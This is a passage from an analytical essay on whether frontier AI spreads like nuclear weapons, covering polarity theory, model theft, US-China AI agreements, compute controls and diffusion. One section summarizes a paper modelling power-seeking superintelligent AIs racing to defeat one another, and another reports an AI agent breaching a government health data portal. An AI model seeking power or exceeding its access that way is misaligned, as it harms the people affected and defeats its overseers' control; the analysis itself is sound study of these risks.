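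Governments don't control all of these decisions. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, note that AI companies can change global security faster than states can write rules, partly through their choices about which models to release. Even a careful American company can't keep a capability scarce if a Chinese one gives it away a few months later. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue on whether their governments could coordinate against these risks. Neither country would benefit if terrorists got a dangerous model, but each may suspect the other of proposing tighter controls to protect its own lead.

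Theft is a problem for both approaches because it can remove the delay Toner relies on. Suppose a country's utilities need 18 months to prepare for a new hacking capability, and criminals would normally get it after 12 months. The utilities are then exposed for six months. If criminals obtain a stolen copy on the first day, the utilities are exposed for all 18 months, and for part of that time the utilities may not know that anyone has it.

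## A world with several AI powers

Every theft, leak or open release can give capable AI to another state. Waltz wanted more states to have nuclear weapons, but he might not have welcomed this, because he never wanted more great powers. He thought the world was safer with two great powers than with several, and he expected nuclear weapons to spread without creating a third.

### Why Waltz preferred two great powers

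When there are three or more great powers, any of them can change sides. A government then has to judge how strong its rivals are and who will fight alongside whom. Waltz thought that states misjudge coalitions more often than they misjudge a single rival, and that such mistakes cause wars. He still held this view after the Cold War, writing that uncertainties about relative strength multiply as the number of powers grows (Waltz 2000).

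When there are only two great powers, each relies mainly on itself. In 1978 the Soviet Union paid more than 90% of the Warsaw Pact's military costs, and the United States paid about 60% of NATO's. West Germany, NATO's second-largest contributor, paid 11.5%. Either superpower could have lost an ally without losing much of its strength. Each also knew that nobody else would deal with a dangerous move by the other, whereas each of several great powers can hope that another will deal with it.

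This clarity has a drawback, because two rivals that watch the whole world may also fight all over it, as the United States did in Vietnam. Waltz's evidence is also weaker here than it looks. The world went from several great powers to two at about the same time as it got nuclear weapons, so we can't tell how much each change contributed to the long peace.

Waltz argues that the bomb would not create new great powers. A great power needs a large economy, a strong military, capable government and favourable geography, and a few warheads supply none of these. Around 1980, Japan's economy was nearly as large as the Soviet Union's, but Japan could not compete with it militarily. Middle powers also can't become a great power by combining their arsenals, because "nuclear forces do not add up". Merging two mediocre forces achieves little, since the quality of missiles, sensors and command systems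 matters more than the number of warheads. To build better systems, several European states would have had to share all their research and production, and no state would depend so completely on partners whose decision to fire might lead to its destruction.

### Whether AI capability adds up

Allies can pool AI capability more effectively than nuclear forces. Suppose one country has a near-frontier model and 10,000 chips, while two allies have 20,000 chips each but no good model. If the first country shares its weights, the three can run the model on 50,000 chips, five times as many as before. Each copy runs separately, so it hardly matters that the chips are in different countries.

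Model quality doesn't add up in this way, so at first the alliance's best model is the best one that any member brings. The allies could pool their chips to train a better one, but a training run spread over distant data centres wastes some of its compute. If it wastes half, the alliance's 50,000 chips do the work of 25,000. Data adds up well when each ally has collected something different, such as sonar recordings from different seas.

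The fear of national suicide is also a weaker obstacle to sharing AI. A country that shares its model with an ally to translate documents or repair software doesn't make its survival depend on that ally's decisions. But it can't take the weights back if the ally becomes an enemy, and every copy is another that could be stolen. The country could keep the weights and let its allies use the model over a network, but those allies would then depend on it much as customers depend on a company.

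Several middle powers could together become a third AI power, although none could do so alone. Waltz would probably dislike this, because governments would again have to guess which coalitions would form and how long they would last.

### How complexity grows

A group of *n* powers has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Two powers make one pair, five make ten, and nine (the number of states with nuclear weapons today) make 36. The number of possible wars grows much faster, because each power can join either side or stay out.

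| Powers | Pairs | Ways to form two opposing sides, with or without neutrals |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 90 |
| 9 | 36 | 9,330 |

Most of these wars are implausible, such as one in which Britain joins North Korea against France. The table gives an upper limit on the number of wars a government might have to consider, and a few firm alliances greatly reduce that number.

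Three powers also can't all feel safe if each has to match the other two combined, whereas two powers can both feel safe by being equal. Suppose the three have strengths *A*, *B* and *C*. If *A* is at least *B* + *C*, and *B* is at least *A* + *C*, adding the two conditions gives 0 ≥ 2*C*, which is impossible if *C* has any strength. At most one of the three can match the other two combined, so all three have a reason to keep building.

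The nuclear states Waltz describes don't have this problem. The National Interest quotes him as saying that when nobody can launch a reliable disarming attack, "force comparisons are irrelevant". Comparisons matter more in AI, because one side's hacking systems and drones have to fight the other's. The problem is therefore worst for capabilities that add up when allies combine them and that also have to beat a rival's.

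### What third parties do to agreements

An attack is harder to trace when more powers could have launched it, and a third power can exploit this by attacking one of two rivals and leaving evidence that points to the other.

Threats to sabotage dangerous AI projects also become less reliable. Suppose stopping such a project is worth 100 to every other power, whoever does it, and the one that acts loses 30. A lone rival will act. If there are several, each would rather let another do it, which game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. In the standard solution for identical rivals that can't coordinate, nobody acts about 9% of the time with two rivals, 20% with four and 25% with eight. Real governments can talk to each other, but they may disagree about which of them should act.

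An agreement to slow down has a similar weakness. Suppose the United States and China stop developing better models for a year, while a third power that is six months behind carries on. The third power would catch up halfway through the year and finish six months ahead. It might progress more slowly if it had relied on the leaders' published research, but neither leader could count on that.

The main AI arrangement between governments so far includes only the United States and China. At a summit in September 2026, they agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Before the next talks, in Shenzhen in November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported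 that the two countries would also use the dialogue to share testing methods.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says the channel still needs each government to first require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments must then, he says, agree on how serious an incident has to be before one warns the other. He thinks an AI agent breaking into computers in either country is one likely trigger for a warning. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

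Australia has already said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, an incident that falls outside the channel between Washington and Beijing. Australia can call Washington, its ally, but it can't use that channel to warn China or receive a warning from it. Five AI powers would need ten channels for every pair to have its own. A single shared channel would be simpler, but a government might report less if all its rivals were listening.

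According to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, Trump and Xi also agreed in November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement. Even a written promise would not bind a third state, and an American or Chinese general who feared that state's faster weapons would have a reason to want an exception.

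### Which states have frontier AI

Only two countries now develop models at or near the frontier. American companies have the best ones, and Chinese companies are usually some months behind. France has Mistral, but Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, noted in June that Mistral's most advanced model ranked 114th on one leaderboard. Britain is home to much of Google DeepMind, but an American company owns it. Many other governments can run a near-frontier model because Chinese companies give theirs away, though they may not be able to train the next one.

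All of these countries depend on foreign suppliers for chips. Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print their circuits. The United States is in the best position, since its suppliers are friendly and it has much control over who else can buy. But China claims Taiwan, so America's lead depends on factories that its main rival might one day control. Mistral and other European developers rely on chips that American companies design and Taiwan makes.

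China can't buy ASML's most advanced machines, so it can't make advanced chips cheaply or in large numbers. Bessent says in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that the best chip China may buy is the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, and that China is ordering few while it develops its own. He thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Ferguson also describes a clear Chinese lag. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Washington moved in November to stop Chinese companies from renting AI chips remotely. China is stronger in electricity and in how fast it builds data centres, and it has a near monopoly on gallium and germanium, two materials used in electronics.

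AI has two leading powers and a growing number of users, which is close to what Waltz expected of nuclear weapons. Stealing a model wouldn't be enough to make a country a third leading power, because it would still need the chips and engineers to train a successor.

### The case for one leader

Some Americans think even two leading powers are too many. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that democracies led by the United States need a decisive lead in superintelligence. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligent AI could do decades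 of military research so quickly that a lead of one to three years would be as decisive. If AI began improving itself very fast, he thinks even a lead of months could be enough.

He also thinks a long lead is safer. A government might need to stop for six months during this rapid progress to make sure it could control its AI. A government with a two-year lead would still be 18 months ahead after stopping, but one with a two-month lead would end up four months behind, so it would probably not stop.

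Aschenbrenner doubts that a treaty could provide the same safety. In the 1980s the superpowers could agree to cut their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few more would have gained either side little. Cheating on an AI treaty would gain a country far more if a lead of a few months is decisive. Aschenbrenner would have the United States wait until it was clearly winning and then offer China a deal. Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of AI, and China would accept rules on safety and the spread of the technology.

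Ferguson reports that Anthropic wants American policy to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, mainly by restricting China's access to chips. A two-year lead would be several times longer than the present one. Anthropic sells AI models and would benefit commercially from such a policy. Bessent makes a more modest argument in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026), calling American AI companies "our shield" against foreign AI. A shield requires only enough of a lead for the better model to find and repair flaws before a rival's model can exploit them, and even a few months might be enough for well-run networks.

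The Gulf War is a poor guide to a contest with China because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on superintelligence being able to defeat nuclear deterrents. He thinks this is likely, but Fearon doubts it.

### The case against one leader

A lead in AI takes time to become decisive, and the rival can see it growing. Aschenbrenner concedes that the incentive to strike first would be "tremendous" in the meantime. Ferguson thinks China might act against Taiwan before the gap widens further. It might do so without invading, by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and daring the United States to resist. Ferguson compares the present to 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, and recommends détente between the two superpowers based on AI arms control.

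Aschenbrenner's deal is also hard to believe. Once the United States could defeat China easily, it could break its promise not to interfere, and the next president might want to. China would know this while it still had the power to resist, so it would have good reason to act before the deal is offered.

Past American dominance gave Washington only limited control over other states. The US nuclear monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb, and in 1998, when the United States had no serious rival, it could not stop India and Pakistan from testing theirs. Waltz thought that no state stays dominant for long, because a dominant power takes on too many tasks and frightens other states even when it behaves well. Aschenbrenner can answer that no earlier lead was comparable to the one superintelligence would give. But if he is right, China has even more reason to attack before the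 United States gains that lead.

A dominant power could also be dangerous to its own citizens. Aschenbrenner warns that a dictator with a perfectly obedient robot army would never have to fear a coup or a popular revolt. An elected president with the same army would also have less reason to fear either one, and could stay in power just by ending honest elections. The United States has courts and a free press, but they have never had to restrain a government that didn't need human soldiers.

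### The Polarity Problem

*The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, examines mathematically whether one superintelligent AI will defeat all the others or several will survive. Its actors are AI systems that seek power for themselves, but the basic reasoning can also apply to states.

In their simplest model, a leader attacks as soon as it can, and a second AI prepares a defence. The leader wins permanently if

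attack time < lag + defence time

where the lag is how far the second AI is behind, and the other two are how long each side needs to prepare. If the lag is 60 days, an attack takes 6 and a defence takes 3, the leader wins easily. If the lag is 15 days and an attack takes 30, the second AI finishes its defence on day 18 and survives.

Theft reduces the lag. In the first example, a thief that copied the leader's AI on the day it appeared would need only 3 days to prepare against an attack that takes 6. But if defence takes longer than attack, the leader wins even with no lag. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think defence is fairly likely to take longer in hacking, at least when both sides invest little, because an attacker needs only one flaw while the defender has to find nearly all of them. A thief with fewer chips would also take longer to prepare its defence, which the simple model doesn't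 include.

In the model, several actors are more likely to survive as the number of actors grows. If the leader has a 92% chance of defeating any one rival, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of defeating all four of four rivals is about 72%, and all eight of eight about 51%. The leader also has to divide its resources among more attacks. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has a further reason to defend itself, since a stronger one may be about to attack.

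This last result seems to contradict Waltz, who thinks uncertainty about relative strength causes wars. The difference comes from what each actor could lose. In the model, an AI that attacks and neglects its defence may disappear permanently, so uncertainty makes it careful. The governments of 1914 expected to survive a defeat, so they were willing to act on a guess about relative strength. Uncertainty among AI powers should therefore restrain them only if they think a mistake could destroy them.

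Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think several superintelligent AIs would be safer for humanity than one. If each AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values, a single AI probably won't share them, but a large group will almost certainly include some that do. They admit that endless war among the AIs could reverse this conclusion, and that adding more projects makes it harder to prevent dangerous AI from appearing at all. Their model has only one round and leaves out bargaining.

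If a state can already retaliate with nuclear weapons against any attack, a rival's lead in AI can't be decisive unless AI makes that deterrent ineffective.

### Sharing control of compute

Some proposals would keep several sovereign powers but put the chips under joint control. In one design, an international organization would gather most of the compute for frontier AI into a few closely watched sites, develop the models there, and let member states use them for approved purposes. Its executive would at first have strong powers, like those of the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany and four other countries under a common authority after the Second World War.

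Members could also stop the organization if it abused its power. About 30% of them, voting together, could switch off the chips. The sites would be remote so that, as a last resort, a single state could destroy them without killing many people. This extends MAIM from two rivals to a larger group and gives its members something to lose besides their own projects.

The 30% rule would let two states out of five, or three out of nine, shut down everyone's most advanced AI. This would protect small members from a powerful majority, but a small group could also use it for blackmail. The design also requires inspectors to find nearly all the important chips. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned such weapons. A state that cheats may also need fewer chips for its AI every year. Someone who stole the organization's best model could run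 it on machines that no member could switch off.

Getting the leading state to join may be the hardest part. States will accept such close supervision only if they believe a long lead in AI would be decisive. But a leader that believes this, and expects to win, may prefer to keep its lead. The best time to persuade it is while the race is close enough that it could still lose. A rival that steals its models helps keep the race close.

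## Whether AI spreads like a weapon

Anyone who counts AI powers has to assume that a state either has the technology or lacks it. Waltz and Sagan reasonably assumed the same about nuclear weapons, but disagreed about what happens when one more state gets them. Frontier AI differs from nuclear weapons in six ways, and each difference weakens a particular part of their arguments.

| Point | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI | What the difference weakens |
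|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | Destruction, or the threat of it | Most kinds of office, scientific and military work | Waltz's belief that most governments don't want it enough |
| Threshold or gradient | A first working bomb | Steady improvement | The closing window that tempts officers to attack |
| Main ingredient | Scarce uranium or plutonium | Files that anyone can copy, and scarce chips | Waltz's condition that spread be gradual |
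| Production | Visible fuel plants, easily hidden assembly | Visible data centres, easily hidden copies | Threats and attacks that depend on knowing who has it |
| Owners | States | Mostly companies | Waltz's cautious governments and Sagan's civilian control |
| Source of value | Possession | Use | Waltz's view that a small force is enough |

### The six points

AI is a general-purpose technology, used across most of the economy and improved by its users, whereas a nuclear warhead can only be used to destroy or threaten. Michael Horowitz, who also studied how new nuclear states behave, argues in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that AI has more in common with electricity or the combustion engine than with a missile. For example, similar image-recognition methods can tag holiday photos and sort video from American military drones.

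Waltz thought most governments didn't want the bomb much. Demand for AI isn't limited in this way, because a government with no enemies still wants it for hospitals and tax offices. That government may also get military capabilities it didn't ask for. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) explains that companies train models to have general skills in areas such as mathematics, coding and science because this attracts more customers. A model that someone buys for spreadsheets or drug discovery therefore also has some competence in the geometry of explosives.

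The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had a clear moment of success because an explosion proves that a bomb works. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI Is Not a Milestone*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will have no such moment. When OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, some prominent commentators called it a kind of AGI, while others saw only a small improvement.

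The military officers in Sagan's argument want to attack before a rival gets the bomb, so they have a deadline. Without a clear threshold for AI, nobody can tell when that deadline is, so the pressure to attack may be weaker at any given moment but may also never go away. The nuclear threshold is also less clear than the debate suggests. Allison and Herzog describe states that "hedge" by building up civilian nuclear skills while putting off any decision about weapons.

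Uranium and plutonium are scarce, but a state can copy an AI model for an ally and still keep its own, so the number of holders can grow much faster than Waltz wanted.

Nuclear weapons and frontier AI both require an early stage of production that is easier to detect than what follows. Enriching uranium usually takes a large plant and gives off detectable traces, whereas a small laboratory may be enough to assemble the weapon, so inspectors have concentrated on the fuel. Similarly, satellites can detect the data centre where a company trains a model, but not a single server running a copy. Someone who steals plutonium or model weights skips the early stage. The plutonium's owner could discover the theft by weighing what was left, but a company whose weights are stolen still has them, so it can't discover the theft by checking whether they are there.

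Governments own nuclear weapons, but companies own nearly all frontier models and choose many of the customers. Anthropic, for example, chose who could use its Mythos model, one of the most powerful hacking tools in the world. According to Ferguson, it gave access to more than 50 large organizations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, along with $100 million in credits to use the model.

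Sagan's account of how organizations behave applies to AI companies much better than the restraints he and Waltz describe, as OpenAI's handling of its warnings in 2026 suggests. Waltz relies on leaders' fear of losing cities and Sagan on elected civilian control, and neither applies neatly to a company's executives.

Finally, a missile can deter an enemy without being launched, and Waltz saw little use for more of them once a state had a few. A model is valuable only when it is used, so a state that already has a good one still gains from more chips, more trained staff and more offices that use it. Counting the states that have a frontier model is therefore a much poorer way to gauge their power than counting nuclear states.

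### Chips and fissile material

The best argument for treating AI like a nuclear weapon is that compute resembles fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb. Kembery quotes Sastry and colleagues (2024), who call compute "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Governments can see large data centres, stop companies from selling chips to a particular country, and count the chips sold. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips. The amount of compute used in training also roughly indicates how capable a model will be, so regulators can set a threshold above which developers must meet extra rules, as the European Union has done.

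Inspectors use fissile material in much the same way, estimating from its weight roughly how many bombs a state could make. But physics keeps the amount needed for a bomb fairly stable, while the compute needed for a given level of AI halves every 8.4 months, according to an estimate Kembery cites, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 13 months.

Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today. If the trend continued for five years, training one just as good in the same time would take about 700 of the same chips, or about 4,100 at the slow end of the range and 40 at the fast end. A government that designed its inspections for 100,000 chips would miss training runs of all three sizes. Because the range is so wide, it also couldn't tell in advance how quickly its rules would become useless.

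Kembery uses the name "Big Compute" for the world that regulators have planned for, and expects "Proliferation" to replace it, at least partly. Models may become smaller, people may add tools that make existing models more capable, and developers may train across many scattered machines instead of in one large data centre. Frontier models could speed up these changes by helping researchers find more efficient methods.

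If dangerous models became small and cheap, most of the nuclear debate would no longer apply to them. Military officers would have no large site to attack, governments would often not know whom to threaten, and nobody could count how many actors had the models. Kembery begins with physicist Emilio Segrè's remark that all the planning for the atomic bomb would have failed if a few nuclear properties had differed by a factor of two. Physics made the bomb hard to build, but nothing guarantees that dangerous AI will stay as hard to build as it is today.

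A shortage of chips also prevents less than a shortage of fissile material. A state without enough uranium or plutonium can't make even one bomb, but a state with very few chips can still run one copy of a stolen model. The comparison works much better for training new frontier models and for using AI on a national scale. Anthropic believes stricter controls could give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI industry, according to Ferguson. An advantage that large could decide who leads in AI, even though, by Waltz's reasoning, the same advantage in warheads might make little difference.

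### Capabilities that resemble weapons

Some AI capabilities are dangerous enough to invite comparison with nuclear weapons, whatever happens to chips. Mythos found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to give an ordinary user complete control of a machine. Naveen Krishnan, whom Ferguson quotes, compares Mythos to the atomic bomb because he thinks it favours attackers over defenders.

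Ferguson calls his comparison with the American atomic monopoly imperfect, and the timing is one reason. That monopoly lasted four years, whereas Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within 6 to 18 months. Ferguson wrote in June 2026 that another American model, GPT-5.5, might already have done so. Even a six-month lead could frighten China, however.

The bomb comparison also leaves out defence, since a company can use a model like Mythos to repair its own software. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay on extraordinary government intervention, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Anyone could download these tools, and defenders benefited a great deal because they could test their own systems from the inside. But in the early days of the internet, 15-year-olds knocked major shopping sites and search engines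 offline before defences improved. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals and small government agencies to be at real risk this time.

AI may also help nuclear weapons spread. Allison and Herzog worry that models could guide less experienced engineers through work that once required experts, while 3D printing makes parts for centrifuges outside the usual export controls. To study this, they subtract the world's ability to detect a secret programme, *D*, from a state's ability to hide one, *P*:

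advantage = *P* − *D*

They set *P* at 20 and *D* at 50, so detection starts 30 points ahead. In their model, *P* rises quickly with commercial AI before levelling off, while *D* rises in jumps, as it did after inspectors discovered Iraq's secret programme in 1991. If *P* doubled every two years at first and *D* stayed the same, hiding would overtake detection in a little over two and a half years. The starting values are arbitrary, so this illustrates rather than forecasts how long governments might have if they waited for another crisis before improving detection.

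Allison and Herzog also discuss Alexander Montgomery, who is more optimistic because states have often struggled to fit new technology into their nuclear programmes. They reply that commercial AI already has skilled users everywhere, and compare them to Ukraine's drone-racing hobbyists, who gave its army a head start with military drones. If they are right, AI would weaken Waltz's reassurance that only a capable state can build a bomb, although anyone building one would still need uranium, which a model can't supply.

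### Power through use

*AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, makes the fullest argument against treating AI as a weapon. They think AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because people have to build useful products, learn new skills and reorganize their work. For accidents, they prefer to compare AI with nuclear power. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but never raced to build reactors carelessly, because a reactor accident mostly harms the country that runs the reactor. They expect the harm from AI accidents to be mainly local too.

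The health portal breach that Australia blames on an OpenAI agent counts against that last point. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI and, in their discussion of accidents, attacks on foreign countries. Their argument so far limits how much of AI can be compared to weapons, but leaves open whether the comparison fits the part that most concerned Waltz and Sagan.

They make a stronger case against relying on nonproliferation. If only a few companies are allowed to offer powerful models, most applications will depend on those models, and a flaw in one could affect them all, just as computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many people used Windows. Keeping models scarce also fails when somebody leaks or steals one, especially if governments have neglected other defences.

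*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that a gradual effect doesn't make AI a continuation of older technologies. The objection is fair because a technology can spread slowly through offices and still give an attacker something new. Kapoor and Narayanan concede a similar point in their later essay, writing that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organizations to adopt AI.

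Armed forces, however, do have to reorganize to use a new technology well. Horowitz's example is the aircraft carrier, which Britain invented in 1918. The Royal Navy was the best in the world at using battleships, so at first it wanted carriers' planes mainly to spot targets for its battleships. The Japanese and American navies used carriers as mobile airfields and changed naval warfare. Horowitz asks how much money and reorganization a new technology requires, because these determine how fast others can adopt it.

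Horowitz describes two possible futures for AI. If armed forces can use much the same AI as businesses, it will spread quickly and early leads will be short. If the best military uses depend on secret military research, the leaders will keep their advantage longer. In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, he expects early leads to be limited in most uses. His 2018 article dealt only with narrow AI, such as a program that plays Go. Today's models are much more general, which makes the comparison with electricity stronger.

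The American campaign against Iran in 2026 fits parts of both futures. The Pentagon combined Anthropic's Claude with Palantir's Maven software and hit more than 2,000 targets in four days, though Ferguson thinks the press exaggerated AI's role. Claude is a commercial model from a civilian company, but tens of thousands of military staff already used Maven. A state that stole Claude would not also get Maven or the people trained to use it.

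Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes a similar argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). According to *Tomorrow's Electricity*, Wellisz's (2024) review of the book, Ding thinks countries rise by adopting general-purpose technologies across many industries. The usual theory is that a country rises by dominating a few new industries, but Ding told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that he found a very different pattern in the industrial revolutions he studied.

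In the late 19th century, for example, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States did more to spread machine tools and mechanical engineering through its industries. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, Ding says that a technology like electricity matters so much because nearly every sector can adopt it.

Suppose the best AI model raises productivity by 20% wherever people use it, and a year-old model raises it by 15%. A country that uses the best model in 10% of its economy gains 2%, while a country that uses the older model in 40% of its economy gains 6%. If another country stole the best model and also used it in only 10% of its economy, it would gain no more than 2%.

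Kapoor and Narayanan applied Ding's argument to China in 2025. They thought Chinese models were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones, but that the country was much further behind in cloud computing, workforce training and the general use of digital technology. Stealing a model would help China least in these areas, where it was furthest behind. Ding's argument is about growth over decades, though, and a war may end much sooner. A state can also use a model to hack a power company even if its own factories have not adopted AI.

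### Electricity, cyber tools and biology

If AI spreads like electricity, nearly every country will eventually have it, and power will shift towards those that use it best. This should happen slowly enough for governments to adjust, although a country falling behind may still be tempted to attack. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, also expects AGI to follow the pattern of earlier innovations that don't destroy things directly. But an AI model, unlike a power station, can be copied onto a drive, and it can choose its own way to complete a task.

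Cyber tools are a better guide than nuclear weapons to how AI might spread through theft. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency. Within a month, attackers whom the US government later linked to North Korea had used one of the tools in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. The NotPetya attack used the same tool in June. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organizations hadn't installed it.

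If this comparison holds, stolen AI will spread quickly, reach criminals as well as states, and lose some of its value as defenders catch up. Small attacks will also be frequent, since they are hard to deter but rarely serious enough to start a war. Frontier AI could be less stable than this, because a model can look for new flaws, while a tool like the one used in WannaCry exploits a particular one.

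The history of encryption is a warning about controlling files as weapons. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer under the Arms Export Control Act. Protesters printed encryption code on T-shirts. Courts and later administrations relaxed the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. The case for controlling frontier models is stronger because they can help carry out an attack, while encryption mainly hides information.

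In biology, knowledge spreads much more easily than weapons. Papers about dangerous diseases are widely available, but an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. If AI spreads the same way, governments should worry less about who has a model and more about who can order DNA or use a suitable laboratory. They should also expect long periods without an attack, with a small chance that a single group or accident will cause a disaster. Nuclear-style deterrence would do little to prevent either. The comparison fits hacking poorly because a hacker doesn't need a laboratory.

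### How far AI advances and how fast rivals follow

Some of these comparisons may become more accurate as AI develops. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay, Jake Sullivan (President Biden's national security adviser) and Tal Feldman ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long time, and whether rivals will find it easy or hard to catch up. Their third question, whether China is racing for the frontier, turns the four combinations below into eight possible worlds.

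| | Catching up is hard | Catching up is easy |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches superintelligence | A struggle for a lead that could last | Rapid spread, with short leads and a great need for defences |
| AI levels off | A long contest in research and manufacturing | A contest to adopt AI and sell it abroad |

The comparison to weapons fits best if superintelligence is possible and catching up is hard. Few would have it, and the first government to build it would have to decide whether to stop the others. If catching up is easy, superintelligence would still be dangerous, but Waltz's hope for a gradual spread would fail when the stakes were highest. Ding's argument fits best if AI progress levels off and rivals can easily copy it.

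Rivals currently catch up quickly on models but slowly on chips. Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that software may be easy to copy while the hardware behind it is not.

How rivals catch up therefore matters for policy. American export controls would become almost useless if China developed its own supply of good chips, but they could still slow it down if it relied on theft or imitation. Sullivan and Feldman add that a single national AI project would give little security if rivals could quickly copy whatever it built. If a government spent heavily on such a project without protecting the weights, a rival could steal the model.

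### Which capabilities the weapons frame fits

The frame generally fits a capability better when its holder needs little else to do serious harm. It fits advanced hacking fairly well because a few people with one server can start immediately. It fits the danger of theft better than it fits deterrence, since defenders can repair the flaws hackers exploit and the damage is usually bearable.

AI's ability to help people make biological weapons fits the comparison with nuclear weapons because a biological attack could kill so many people. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks AGI could make weapons of mass destruction available to many more people, even though he expects nuclear deterrence to survive.

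Automated AI research fits the nuclear comparison for a different reason. It probably needs enormous data centres, which governments can see, count and attack, so chips resemble fissile material more closely here than anywhere else. The resemblance would be weaker if researchers found a way to automate AI research with far fewer chips.

Finding submarines and stopping missiles are also military capabilities, but they depend on satellites, sensors and interceptors that take years to build. Even if the AI that runs this equipment spreads within hours, these capabilities will spread only as fast as the equipment does.

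The proliferation frame fits most other uses of AI badly. A country that steals a model to translate documents, write software or run its tax office may break the law and hurt the company that made it, but it doesn't give its neighbours much reason to prepare for war.
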